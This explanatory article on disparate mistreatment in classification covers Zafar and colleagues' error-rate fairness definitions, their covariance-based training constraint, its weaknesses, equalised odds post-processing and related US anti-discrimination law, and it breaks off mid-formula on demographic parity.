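# Disparate mistreatment: unequal error rates in classification and which groups gain or lose when they are equalised

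## Classifiers, their errors and the groups they affect

Disparate mistreatment is a difference between social groups in how often an automated decision system makes errors about their members. For instance, a lender's software might reject creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, or a court's risk tool might mark harmless Black defendants as dangerous more often than harmless white ones. Zafar, Valera and colleagues introduced the term in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2017) and argued that such a difference is a form of unfairness in its own right.

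The obvious remedy is to adjust the system until the error rates match. A developer can do this by reducing the system's errors about the group that fared worse or by increasing its errors about the group that fared better, so equal error rates do not by themselves show that anyone is better off.

### Binary classifiers and true labels

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes, conventionally called positive and negative. Its input is a list of facts about a person, called features, such as a loan applicant's income and existing debts or a defendant's age and number of prior offences. Its output is a guess about something the bank or court does not yet know, such as whether the applicant will repay.

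Developers rarely write such a rule by hand. They collect past cases with known answers, and a training procedure searches for the version of the rule that does best on them. In the usual notation, *x* stands for a person's features, *y* for the true answer (1 for positive, −1 for negative) and *ŷ* ("y-hat") for the classifier's prediction. Training picks the settings of the rule, written *θ*, that minimise a loss *L(θ)*, a number that grows as the predictions on past cases get worse. The loss is a single total for everyone, so a mistake about a woman adds as much to it as an equally bad mistake about a man. The procedure will therefore pick a rule that makes more errors in one group if that means fewer errors overall, and a small group has little effect on the total.

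If a classifier uses only income and debt, each person can be plotted as a point on a chart with income on one axis and debt on the other. Logistic regression, one of the simplest and most common classifiers, draws a straight line, called the decision boundary, across the chart and labels everyone on one side positive and everyone on the other side negative. With more features, the boundary is a flat surface in more dimensions. A person's distance from the boundary, with a minus sign on the negative side, works as a score. The classifier labels people positive if their score is zero or above and negative if it is below zero.

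Many real systems report the score itself, often on a scale that is easier to read, and let the bank or judge choose a threshold, the value at or above which a case counts as positive. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. A lender who raises it makes fewer loans to people who will default, but also turns away more people who would have repaid. Usually no threshold gets everyone right, because two applicants with the same income and debts can get the same score even though one will repay and the other won't.

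The true answer *y* is also called the true label or ground truth. Nobody can count errors without it, and it is often hard to obtain. Police who search a pedestrian they have stopped learn whether that person was carrying a weapon, but a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An employer's files record whom the managers hired, not who would have done the job well. If those managers were prejudiced, a classifier that copied their decisions perfectly would still have an error rate of zero when measured against those records.

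### Four outcomes and five error rates

Each case falls into one of four categories, depending on its predicted label and its true label. In an example with invented counts, a lender runs its classifier on 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 would repay and 400 would default. A positive prediction means "will repay" and leads to a loan.

| | Predicted to repay (loan) | Predicted to default (no loan) | Total |
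|---|---|---|---|
| **Would repay** | 480 true positives | 120 false negatives | 600 |
| **Would default** | 100 false positives | 300 true negatives | 400 |
| **Total** | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

Five error rates come out of this one table:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative people whom the classifier labels positive: 100 of 400, or 25%.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier labels negative: 120 of 600, or 20%. The other 80% is the true positive rate.
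- The false discovery rate is the share of positive predictions that are wrong: 100 of 580, or about 17%.
- The false omission rate is the share of negative predictions that are wrong: 120 of 420, or about 29%.
- The overall error rate is the share of all predictions that are wrong: 220 of 1,000, or 22%.

The same 100 bad loans give an error rate of 25% or 17%, depending on the denominator. The FPR and FNR are calculated among people with the same true outcome, so an applicant who would repay can use the FNR to estimate the chance of being refused. The false discovery and false omission rates are calculated among people who received the same decision, so a loan manager can use the false discovery rate to estimate what share of approved loans will go bad. Zafar and colleagues suggest using rates of this second kind when acting on a positive prediction is expensive, as when a diagnosis leads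 to costly treatment.

The "positive" class is the one a classifier is meant to detect, and whether a person would want to be in it depends on the application. In lending, the positive class is normally the creditworthy, so a positive prediction is favourable. In crime prediction, a positive prediction is unfavourable. When Zafar and colleagues trained a classifier on records from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool whose error rates became the subject of the field's best-known dispute, the positive class was offenders who reoffended within two years.

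They propose equal false negative rates for loans and equal false positive rates for pretrial decisions because both errors wrongly harm the person being judged. A deserving borrower is refused a loan, or an innocent person is jailed. The errors have opposite names only because the positive class is the favourable one in lending and the unfavourable one in pretrial decisions. So a higher false positive rate for one group doesn't show which group has the grievance unless we also know which class is positive.

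### Sensitive attributes and base rates

A sensitive attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, that defines the groups being compared. It is usually written *z*, and most of the mathematics assumes that *z* is either 0 or 1, although the definitions extend to more values. Most of the traits considered as sensitive attributes come from anti-discrimination laws. For example, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which applies to lending, covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance.

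An attribute-aware classifier may use *z* when making decisions, while an attribute-blind classifier may use only the other features. An attribute-blind classifier's results can still differ between groups, because some of those features will differ on average between men and women or between Black and white applicants.

Groups can also differ in their base rate, the share of a group that is truly positive. In the table above, the base rate is 60%. Suppose a second group of 1,000 applicants has a base rate of 30%, and the classifier has the same FPR and FNR for both groups. In the second group, 240 of the 300 applicants who would repay get loans, as do 175 of the 700 who would default.

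| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 25% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | 17% | 42% |
| False omission rate | 29% | 10% |
| Overall error rate | 22% | 23.5% |
| Share who get a loan | 58% | 41.5% |

Applicants who would repay are equally likely to get a loan in either group, and the same is true of applicants who would default. Yet more than four in ten loans to the second group end in default, compared with about one in six for the first. This difference is due entirely to the groups' base rates, the share of applicants in each who would repay. The measured base rates depend on the labels. If the records understate how many members of a group would have repaid, the group's recorded base rate is too low and every figure in its column changes.

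### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognised two kinds of discrimination before computer scientists took up the subject. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) describes disparate treatment as intentional harm based on a protected trait such as race, sex or disability. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral harms a group disproportionately and without justification, regardless of intent.

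The Supreme Court first accepted claims of disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company had set job criteria that disproportionately screened out Black applicants and had no significant relation to success in the job. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. Constitutional claims still require discriminatory intent.

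Showing a disparity is only the first step in a case of this kind. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employer who requires stockroom workers to be six feet tall. Applicants would first have to show that the rule itself excludes far more women than men. The employer could answer that workers need to reach the top shelves. The applicants could still win by pointing to a less discriminatory way of meeting the same need, such as step stools. To judge whether a disparity is large enough, federal employment guidelines have generally looked for a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most selected group. The invented lender would fall below that threshold, because its second group gets loans at about 72% of the first group's rate (41.5 ÷ 58), even though the two groups have the same FPR and FNR.

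Avoiding disparate impact can conflict with avoiding disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a fire department had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because too few Black and Hispanic candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the white firefighters who had passed, because the department lacked strong evidence that the exam was unjustified.

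Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which directs every agency to deprioritise disparate-impact enforcement. For lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau went further with a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), under which the Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. Two organisations challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the legal groups behind the suit. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the federal employment guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The executive order does not remove private plaintiffs' right to sue,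 which the Congressional Research Service considers well established for employment and housing.

Research on classifiers borrows both terms but strips them down to statistics. In the version that Zafar and colleagues use, a classifier is free of disparate treatment if

P(*ŷ* | *x*, *z*) = P(*ŷ* | *x*),

which means that once the features are known, learning the person's sex or race changes nothing about the prediction. Motive has dropped out. A classifier is free of disparate impact if

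P(*ŷ* = 1 | *z* = 0) = P(*ŷ* = 1 | *z* = 1),

which means that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate, a condition also known as demographic parity. Here the employer's chance to justify the disparity has dropped out. A classifier can therefore show disparate impact in the statistical sense and break no law.

### What the two ideas leave out

Neither formula includes the true label *y*, so both conditions can be checked without knowing whether any decision was correct. The 2016 proposal was meant to fill this gap.

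Zafar and colleagues illustrate disparate mistreatment with a fictitious classifier that decides which pedestrians the police should stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon. There are three men and three women, and two of each are armed. The classifier stops two men and two women, so the stop rates are equal and there is no disparate impact. It makes no mistakes about the men, stopping the two who are armed and not the third. But it stops one armed woman and the unarmed woman, and misses the other armed woman. A check for disparate treatment would flag this classifier, because it makes different decisions about a man and a woman who have the same bulge in their clothing and are equally close to a crime scene. But the check would flag it even if the mistakes were split evenly between the sexes.

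Their second complaint is that disparate impact can mislead when the true labels are available. If the invented lender approved 500 people from each group, the shares would be equal. But at least 100 people in the first group who would have repaid would be refused, since 600 would repay, and at least 200 loans in the second group would go to people who will default, since only 300 would repay. Zafar and colleagues call this reverse discrimination against qualified candidates, and cite *Ricci*. The objection applies less to actual disparate-impact law than to the formula, because an employer can defend a rule that serves the needs of the job. However, that defence concerns the rule as a whole, and an exam may predict good work quite well on average but still fail capable candidates from one group more often than those from another.

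Comparing error rates requires trustworthy labels, a limit that Zafar and colleagues accept. Where the only record is of past human decisions that may have been biased, they consider disparate impact the more suitable notion, and they give recruiting and loan approvals as examples. Lending is also their example of a task that calls for equal false negative rates, but the two cases involve different labels. Errors can be counted against a record of who repaid, at least for people who got loans, but not against a record of whom a loan officer approved in the past.

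## How disparate mistreatment is defined, measured and removed

A classifier is free of disparate mistreatment if it misclassifies every group at the same rate. There are five misclassification rates to choose from, so the definition has five versions. Zafar and colleagues write them as equations for two groups, *z* = 0 and *z* = 1, where *ŷ* ≠ *y* means that the prediction is wrong:

- Overall error rate: P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | *z* = 0) = P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | *z* = 1)
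- False positive rate: P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | *z* = 0, *y* = −1) = P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | *z* = 1, *y* = −1)
- False negative rate: P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | *z* = 0, *y* = 1) = P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | *z* = 1, *y* = 1)
- False omission rate: P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | *z* = 0, *ŷ* = −1) = P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | *z* = 1, *ŷ* = −1)
- False discovery rate: P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | *z* = 0, *ŷ* = 1) = P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | *z* = 1, *ŷ* = 1)

The terms after the vertical bar specify the people for whom the error rate is calculated. For the false positive rate, these are the members of each group whose true label is negative (*y* = −1).

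A classifier can equalise one error rate across groups but not another. The invented lender had the same false positive and false negative rates in both groups, but its false discovery rates were 17% and 42%. A developer therefore has to decide which errors matter most in the application.

Zafar and colleagues use more than one version of the definition. One of their first examples is New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped pedestrians they suspected of carrying an illegal weapon. They write that it would be disparate mistreatment if weapon discovery rates differed between races. The discovery rate is the share of stops that turn up a weapon, which equals one minus the false discovery rate. The false discovery rate is one of the two rates that their training method cannot equalise.

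### Signed gaps

Error rates in real data are almost never exactly equal, so Zafar and colleagues measure how far apart they are:

D_FPR = P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | *z* = 0, *y* = −1) − P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | *z* = 1, *y* = −1)

D_FNR = P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | *z* = 0, *y* = 1) − P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | *z* = 1, *y* = 1)

A value of zero means no disparate mistreatment in that rate, and a positive value means group 0 has the higher rate. The sign is kept because the two signs together show what kind of problem the classifier has.

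When the gaps between two groups' false positive and false negative rates have opposite signs, the classifier favours positive predictions for one group, which has more false positives and fewer false negatives than the other. Moving the decision boundary to correct this can shrink both gaps at once. If the gaps have the same sign, the classifier makes more errors of both kinds on one group, perhaps because that group is harder to classify, and closing one gap can widen the other.

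### The claim about reverse discrimination

Zafar and colleagues recommend their definition for cases where true labels are available and reliable. They argue that in those cases it avoids the reverse discrimination they see in demographic parity. A perfect classifier makes no errors, so it satisfies the definition however much base rates differ between groups.

The argument is weaker for a classifier that makes errors, as all real ones do. A developer can equalise error rates by turning correct decisions about the better-served group into wrong ones. Suppose a bank refuses a creditworthy man to raise the men's false negative rate to the women's. He has much the same complaint as a man refused to make approval rates match. The definition allows this because it depends only on the difference between the error rates, not on their level.

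In the doctoral thesis *Discrimination in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Zafar (2019) gives a reason for looking only at the difference in error rates between groups. Zafar understands discrimination as a wrongful relative disadvantage. Stopping an unarmed person wrongs that person, whether man or woman, but the disadvantage is relative only when the false positive rates for men and women differ.

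### Six pedestrians and three classifiers

The fictitious police classifier from the previous section is C2, one of three that Zafar and colleagues compare. All three decide which of the same six pedestrians to stop. Wrong decisions are in bold.

| | Bulge in clothing | Near a crime scene | Armed | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | stop | stop |
| Man 2 | yes | no | yes | stop | stop | **let go** |
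| Man 3 | no | yes | no | **stop** | let go | **stop** |
| Woman 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | **let go** | stop |
| Woman 2 | yes | no | no | **stop** | **stop** | **stop** |
| Woman 3 | no | no | yes | **let go** | stop | **let go** |

The error rates follow from these decisions. Each cell gives the men's rate first and the women's second.

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 33%, 67% | 0%, 67% | 67%, 67% |
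| False positive rate | 100%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| False negative rate | 0%, 50% | 0%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| False discovery rate | 33%, 50% | 0%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| False omission rate | undefined, 100% | 0%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Share stopped | 100%, 67% | 67%, 67% | 67%, 67% |
| Disparate treatment | no | yes | yes |
| Disparate impact | yes | no | no |
| Disparate mistreatment | yes | yes | no |
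| Total errors | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

C1 does not let any of the men go, so the false omission rate for men is undefined. With men as group 0, C2 has a D_FPR of −1 and a D_FNR of −0.5. Both are negative because C2 makes errors only on women.

Only C3 is free of disparate mistreatment, and it passes all five versions. It also makes the most errors, which Zafar and colleagues do not mention. C3 differs from C1 in one decision. C1 correctly stops Man 2, who is armed, while C3 lets him go. This raises the men's false negative rate from 0% to 50%, the same as the women's. No woman's decision changes, and the police find two of the four weapons instead of three.

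Error rates can also be equalised in other ways. Suppose the police stopped only people who have a bulge in their clothing and are near a crime scene. They would stop Man 1 and Woman 1 and miss one armed person of each sex. All five error rates would be the same for men and women, as would the stop rates, without the rule using sex. This rule makes two errors, half as many as C3, but the definition of disparate mistreatment gives no reason to prefer it.

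The example also shows that equalising error rates can reduce accuracy. Man 2 and Woman 2 have the same features, but only he is armed, so any rule that ignores sex is wrong about at least one of them. Such a rule can make as few as one error, but then one sex has an error and the other has none, so equal rates require at least two errors.

### Why the error rates cannot go straight into training

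Zafar and colleagues want the classifier with the lowest loss among those whose error rates are nearly equal. For the overall error rate, this means solving the following problem:

minimise *L(θ)*

subject to −ε ≤ P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | *z* = 0) − P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | *z* = 1) ≤ ε

The number ε is the largest gap the developer will tolerate. To equalise FPRs or FNRs instead, the developer puts the corresponding probabilities into the constraint.

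This problem is hard to solve because the constraint is not convex. A convex function has a graph shaped like a bowl, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will reach the lowest point. The losses of logistic regression and many other classifiers are convex in *θ*, which is why training them is quick and reliable.

An error rate depends on a count of the people on the wrong side of the decision boundary. A tiny shift of the boundary usually changes nobody's classification, so the rate stays the same until the boundary passes someone, and then it jumps. Where the rate is flat, its gradient is zero and gives an optimiser no direction to follow. Two boundaries may also both meet a constraint on error rates while many of the boundaries between them do not.

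### Covariance as a stand-in

Zafar and colleagues replace the error rate with a quantity that changes gradually as the decision boundary moves. They adapt the idea from their earlier paper on disparate impact, *Fairness Constraints* (2015), which uses the covariance between people's sensitive attribute and their signed distance from the boundary. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. If it is zero, neither group is, on average, further to the positive side of the boundary than the other.

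For disparate mistreatment, only misclassified people should count, so the distance *d(x)* gives way to a new function:

*g* = min(0, *y* · *d(x)*)

The product *y* · *d(x)* is positive when a person is on the correct side of the boundary and negative when they are on the wrong side. So *g* is zero for everyone the classifier gets right and minus their distance from the boundary for everyone else. An applicant who would repay (*y* = 1) gets *g* = 0 if their score is 2 and *g* = −2 if it is −2.

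Two variants count only one kind of error:

- For false positives, *g* = min(0, ((1 − *y*)/2) · *y* · *d(x)*)
- For false negatives, *g* = min(0, ((1 + *y*)/2) · *y* · *d(x)*)

The fraction (1 − *y*)/2 equals 1 for truly negative people and 0 for truly positive people, so only false positives contribute to the first variant. The fraction (1 + *y*)/2 has the opposite values, so only false negatives contribute to the second.

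The covariance, estimated from *N* training cases, is

Cov = (1/*N*) Σ (*z* − *z̄*) · *g*

where *z̄* is the share of people who belong to group 1. The constrained problem is now to minimise *L(θ)* subject to −*c* ≤ Cov ≤ *c*. The threshold *c* controls how strict the constraint is. In their experiments, Zafar and colleagues first train an ordinary classifier and compute its covariance, then set *c* to a fraction of that value and lower the fraction step by step to zero. A developer who wants equal FPRs and equal FNRs adds a separate constraint for each.

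A little algebra shows what the constraint does. If group 0 has *N₀* members and group 1 has *N₁*, then

Cov = (*N₀N₁*/*N*²) × (average *g* in group 1 − average *g* in group 0)

The covariance is therefore zero exactly when the two groups have the same average *g*. A group's average *g* is minus its error rate times the average distance of its errors from the boundary. The constraint equalises this product across the groups.

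Training can meet the constraint by making fewer or smaller errors about the group that fares worse, or by making more or larger errors about the other group. It will use whatever mixture raises the loss least.

### How the computer finds a boundary

The covariance changes gradually, but it is not convex either. Sorting the sum by group gives

(*N₀*/*N*) Σ *g* over group 1 − (*N₁*/*N*) Σ *g* over group 0

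apart from a constant factor. Zafar and colleagues state that *g* is convex in *θ*. For a linear classifier it is in fact concave, meaning that it curves like an upside-down bowl, because the smaller of zero and a straight line is a line that bends downwards. The slip does no damage. Putting a minus sign in front of a concave function makes it convex, so the expression still has one convex part and one concave part.

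Problems built from such parts are called convex-concave programs, and Shen, Diamond and colleagues (2016), in *Disciplined Convex-Concave Programming*, describe a method and a software package for solving them. The method works as follows:

1. Start from some initial setting of *θ*.
2. Replace every part that curves the wrong way with a straight-line approximation at the current *θ*, which makes the whole problem convex.
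3. Solve the convex problem, but allow the solution to break the constraints in return for a penalty added to the loss.
4. Increase the penalty, up to a maximum, and repeat from step 2 with the new *θ* until the process meets a stopping criterion.

Shen and colleagues call this method a heuristic because it may find a solution that is only the best among those nearby, and a different starting point may lead to a different answer. In one of their tests, which was to recover a string of 100 binary digits from a noisy transmission, its error rates were very similar to those of a much slower method that finds the best solution overall. Zafar advises running the method from several random starting points and keeping the best result. Because the penalty has a maximum, the final solution may still break a constraint, so the largest remaining violation, which the software reports, is also worth checking.

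Zafar and colleagues list as a limitation that their method is not guaranteed to find an optimum. This makes it hard to measure how much equalising error rates reduces accuracy. If accuracy falls after a developer adds the constraint, the loss may be necessary to equalise error rates, or the solver may have missed a better boundary.

### Leaving the sensitive attribute out of decisions

The developer needs everyone's group to compute the covariance during training, but the finished classifier can work without it. If the developer leaves the group *z* out of the features *x*, the classifier gives the same answer for any two people with the same *x*. It then meets the statistical definition of no disparate treatment while the constraint limits disparate mistreatment. Zafar and colleagues present this as the main advantage over a method that Moritz Hardt and colleagues developed at the same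 time, which sets a separate threshold for each group and so requires each person's group for every decision.

Disparate treatment here means only the explicit use of a sensitive attribute such as race. In *Fairness Constraints*, a journal article that extends both earlier papers, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that under US law a decision maker can also commit disparate treatment by deliberately relying on a feature that correlates with race, such as a person's neighbourhood, but they set such cases aside. A constrained classifier does not take a person's race as an input, but training sets its weights partly according to their effect on racial groups.

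Leaving the attribute out can also make the constraint much less effective. Zafar trained a classifier on the COMPAS data without race as a feature, with constraints on both error rates. The gaps were 0.16 in FPR and −0.28 in FNR, almost the same as the 0.18 and −0.29 of an unconstrained classifier that did use race. Zafar suggests in the thesis that the four remaining features may have been too few, and reports no such failure on the stop-and-frisk data.

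### Why zero covariance can leave a gap

Since the constraint equalises the error rate times the errors' average distance from the boundary, groups with very different error rates can satisfy it. Suppose each group has 100 members. The classifier makes 30 errors in one group, each at a distance of 1, and 10 errors in the other, each at a distance of 3. The distances add up to 30 in both groups, so the covariance is zero, but the error rates are 30% and 10%.

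Equal error rates do not always bring the covariance close to zero, although Zafar and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they do. Two groups that each have an error rate of 20% will have a covariance well away from zero if one group's errors are much further from the boundary. In their 2019 article, they note for disparate impact that zero covariance does not guarantee equal rates, which is why they call the covariance a proxy. They still maintain that equal rates lead to a covariance near zero.

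They illustrate the problem with a made-up set of ten men and six women, each with a single feature. The men are split evenly between the two sides of the boundary. Five of the women are just on the negative side, and the sixth is far into the positive side. Her distance cancels that of the other five, so the covariance is zero, although the classifier labels 50% of the men and only 17% of the women positive. The example concerns disparate impact, but a single extreme error can distort the covariance for disparate mistreatment in the same way. In one of their experiments on artificial data, a covariance threshold of zero still left the two groups with false positive rates of 15% and 10%.

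Later researchers studied the same weakness, mostly for demographic parity. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, trace it to people far from the boundary. Each person counts as 0 or 1 in a rate, but distance has no upper limit, so a few people can dominate the covariance. Yao and colleagues replace distance with an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends, and prove an upper limit on the remaining difference between groups.

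The function min(0, ·) has the same defect because it has no lower bound. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) compares such proxies with the true difference in positive predictions for every linear boundary through a small synthetic dataset. Neither plain distance nor min(0, ·) tracked the true difference accurately.

Another problem is that when *c* is above zero, training can meet the constraint partly by shrinking the weights, which doesn't change any decisions. For a linear classifier, Zafar and colleagues use the raw score as the distance from the boundary. Halving all the weights halves every score and the covariance, but leaves the boundary where it was.

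*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021), which tests several methods on public-policy problems, uses the covariance constraint to equalise FNRs and sets a tolerance of 0.0001 to remove the disparities entirely. The constraint cannot guarantee that, however small the tolerance. Checking whether the error rates are equal requires counting the errors, preferably on people who were not in the training data.

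### A correction for base rates

The 2017 formula for false positives also had a flaw, which the authors corrected in 2019. It averages *g* over all members of a group, including the truly positive members, for whom *g* is always zero. A covariance of zero therefore equalises false positives as a share of the whole group, rather than as a share of its truly negative members, which is the FPR.

Zero covariance can still leave two groups with different false positive rates (FPRs). For example, two groups of loan applicants each have 1,000 members, of whom 400 in the first group and 700 in the second would default. A false positive is a defaulter who is predicted to repay. If false positives in both groups are equally far from the decision boundary on average, zero covariance means that both groups have the same number of them. With 100 in each group, the FPR is 25% in the first (100 of 400)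 and 14% in the second (100 of 700).

The corrected formula averages only over truly negative people when it deals with false positives:

Cov = (1/*N⁻*) Σ (*z* − *z̄*) · *g*, summed over cases with *y* = −1

where *N⁻* is the number of such cases and *z̄* is now the share of them in group 1. The version for false negatives uses only truly positive people. As Zafar and colleagues put it, the old version "would not fully remove disparate mistreatment" when base rates differ.

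The flaw could not show up in the 2017 paper's artificial data, where half of each group was truly positive. It could have affected the results on COMPAS, where 52% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. In 2017 Zafar and colleagues suggested that the gaps remaining in those results were probably due to the small dataset. With constraints on both rates, the gaps were 0.03 in FPR and −0.11 in FNR, compared with −0.02 and −0.03 with the corrected formula. The correction may not account for all of the improvement, because the later experiment also used 70% of the data for training instead of 50%.

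### Small samples and the two missing rates

The covariance in the constraint is only an estimate from the training cases, so small datasets are a problem. The 2017 experiment on COMPAS had 2,639 training cases. The correction for base rates makes the problem worse, because each constraint then relies on only part of the data. Zafar warns that the estimate may be poor if the training set contains few truly negative or few truly positive people. Hardt and colleagues' method should need less data, because it adjusts thresholds on a single score instead of setting a weight for every feature.

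The method does not cover false discovery or false omission rates. The FPR is calculated over people who are truly negative, a group that stays the same wherever the boundary is, whereas the false discovery rate is calculated over people the classifier labels positive, and that group changes as the boundary moves. The covariance is still easy to write down, but Zafar and colleagues could not readily convert it into a convex-concave constraint, and in 2019 they again left this to future work.

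By then, *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) had proposed an algorithm that can handle rates of this kind with provable guarantees. The algorithm replaces the original constraints, which are not convex in general, with a family of simpler linear ones.

### The 2019 framework

The 2019 article turns the method into a general framework for classifiers with a decision boundary and a convex loss, including support vector machines, which are trained to leave a wide margin between the two classes. The framework also handles attributes with more than two values. For race, a developer creates a yes-or-no attribute for each racial group and adds a constraint for each. A classifier can still treat women and Black people fairly on average but Black women badly. To prevent this, the developer can add a constraint for every combination of race and sex.

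The article also borrows a reversed form of the problem from *Fairness Constraints*, the 2015 paper on disparate impact. The developer sets a limit on the loss and minimises the covariance, instead of minimising the loss under a fairness constraint. This is meant to reflect the business necessity defence available to employers in disparate-impact law. A stricter form limits the loss for each person separately. It can guarantee that a chosen set of people who got a favourable decision from the original classifier will all keep it when the developer imposes fairness. Equality then has to come from moving other people across the decision boundary.

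Zafar and colleagues offer these reversed forms only for disparate impact. The equivalent problem for disparate mistreatment requires minimising a convex-concave function, which they report the standard solvers did not support.

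## How it relates to other fairness criteria

Several versions of disparate mistreatment also go by other names, because other researchers were working on the same idea. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined equalised odds in October 2016, the month in which Zafar and colleagues first released their own proposal. A classifier satisfies equalised odds if people with the same true label are equally likely to get a positive prediction whichever group they belong to:

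P(*ŷ* = 1 | *y*, *z* = 0) = P(*ŷ* = 1 | *y*, *z* = 1), for both values of *y*

Equalised odds requires that people with the same true label have the same probability of a positive prediction, whichever group they belong to. This probability is the FPR for truly negative people and the true positive rate (TPR), which is one minus the FNR, for truly positive people. Equalised odds therefore means that there is no disparate mistreatment in either the FPR or the FNR.

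Two related criteria each equalise only one of the error rates. Equal opportunity means equal TPRs, and so equal FNRs. Hardt and colleagues meant it for cases where the positive label is the desirable one, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) defines predictive equality as equal FPRs. That paper deals with decisions to release or detain defendants, where a false positive is someone detained needlessly.

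Researchers do not always use these names consistently. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes equal opportunity as equality of false positive rates.

Equal overall error rates do not guarantee equalised odds, and equalised odds does not guarantee equal overall error rates. A group's overall error rate is its FNR times its base rate, plus its FPR times the remaining share of the group. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups would repay. In the first group, a lender approves 40% of the defaulters and refuses nobody who would repay. In the second, it refuses 40% of those who would repay and approves no defaulters. The overall error rate is 20% in both groups, but all the wrongful refusals fall on the second. The invented lender in the earlier example met equalised odds, but its overall error rates were 22% and 23.5%.

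### ROC curves and group thresholds

Zafar and colleagues build their constraint into training, whereas Hardt and colleagues adjust the classifier after training. They usually start from a score and choose a threshold for each group using a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the TPR (vertical axis) against the FPR (horizontal axis) for every possible threshold. When the threshold is so high that nobody counts as positive, both rates are zero. Lowering it moves the point up and to the right, until everyone counts as positive and both rates are 100%. Random guessing gives a diagonal line between these corners, and better scores give curves that rise further above it.

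Each group has its own ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. Equal opportunity requires the groups to have the same true positive rate, and one threshold per group is enough for that. Equalised odds also requires the same false positive rate. Thresholds alone can achieve this only where the curves meet, which may be only at the two corners, where the classifier labels everyone positive or everyone negative.

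Hardt and colleagues get round this by randomising. If a lender picks at random between two thresholds for each member of a group, the group's error rates fall on the straight line between the two corresponding points on its curve. Each group can therefore reach any point between its curve and the diagonal. The best point that all groups can reach is on whichever curve is lowest there, so the group that the score predicts worst limits the error rates that every group can have.

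The method also works on a classifier that gives only yes-or-no answers. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) describes it as choosing four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original prediction. Each is the chance that a person with that combination gets a positive final prediction. The method uses the four probabilities that produce the fewest errors while satisfying equalised odds.

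For instance, suppose a classifier approves 20% of the defaulters in both groups, but 80% of the creditworthy applicants in the first group and only 50% in the second. The lender can satisfy equalised odds by leaving the second group's decisions alone and holding a lottery in the first. Applicants predicted to repay get a loan with a probability of 60%, and those predicted to default with a probability of 10%. The first group's rates are then

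TPR = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5

FPR = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2

which match the second group's. Nobody in the second group has gained anything, and creditworthy applicants in the first are much less likely to get a loan.

Hardt and colleagues tested their criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, grouped by race. The true label was whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on any debt over the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed a lender that profits from people with more than an 82% chance of avoiding this. The lender earned most when it chose the most profitable threshold for each race separately. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of that maximum, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

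With a single threshold, Black people who would not default found it much harder to qualify for a loan than others did, while under demographic parity they found it easier. Hardt and colleagues argue that their criteria shift the burden of poor predictions from the badly predicted group to the lender, who then has a reason to collect better data. Under equalised odds, however, creditworthy borrowers bore part of that burden, because lending was more cautious than under equal opportunity and they found it slightly harder to get a loan, whatever their race.

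Hardt and colleagues' adjustment needs only summary statistics on scores, groups and outcomes, so an outsider can make it without seeing the features or retraining the model. Zafar and colleagues' training constraint can work without people's groups at decision time, but it is then less accurate. On artificial data, Zafar and colleagues found that the two methods were equally accurate when both could use the sensitive attribute. Without the attribute, the accuracy of their own method was about 5% lower.

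Awasthi and colleagues proved that, even if some group labels in the data used for the adjustment are wrong, the adjustment cannot widen the gap in either rate under two conditions. Among people with the same true label and group, mistakes in the group labels must be unrelated to the original predictions. For each true label, the shares of the two groups that are recorded in the wrong group must add up to no more than 100%. The result also assumes that the lender knows people's true groups when it makes the final decisions.

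### Demographic parity and base rates

Demographic parity compares selection rates, the shares of each group that get a positive prediction. The people selected are either truly positive or truly negative, so

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

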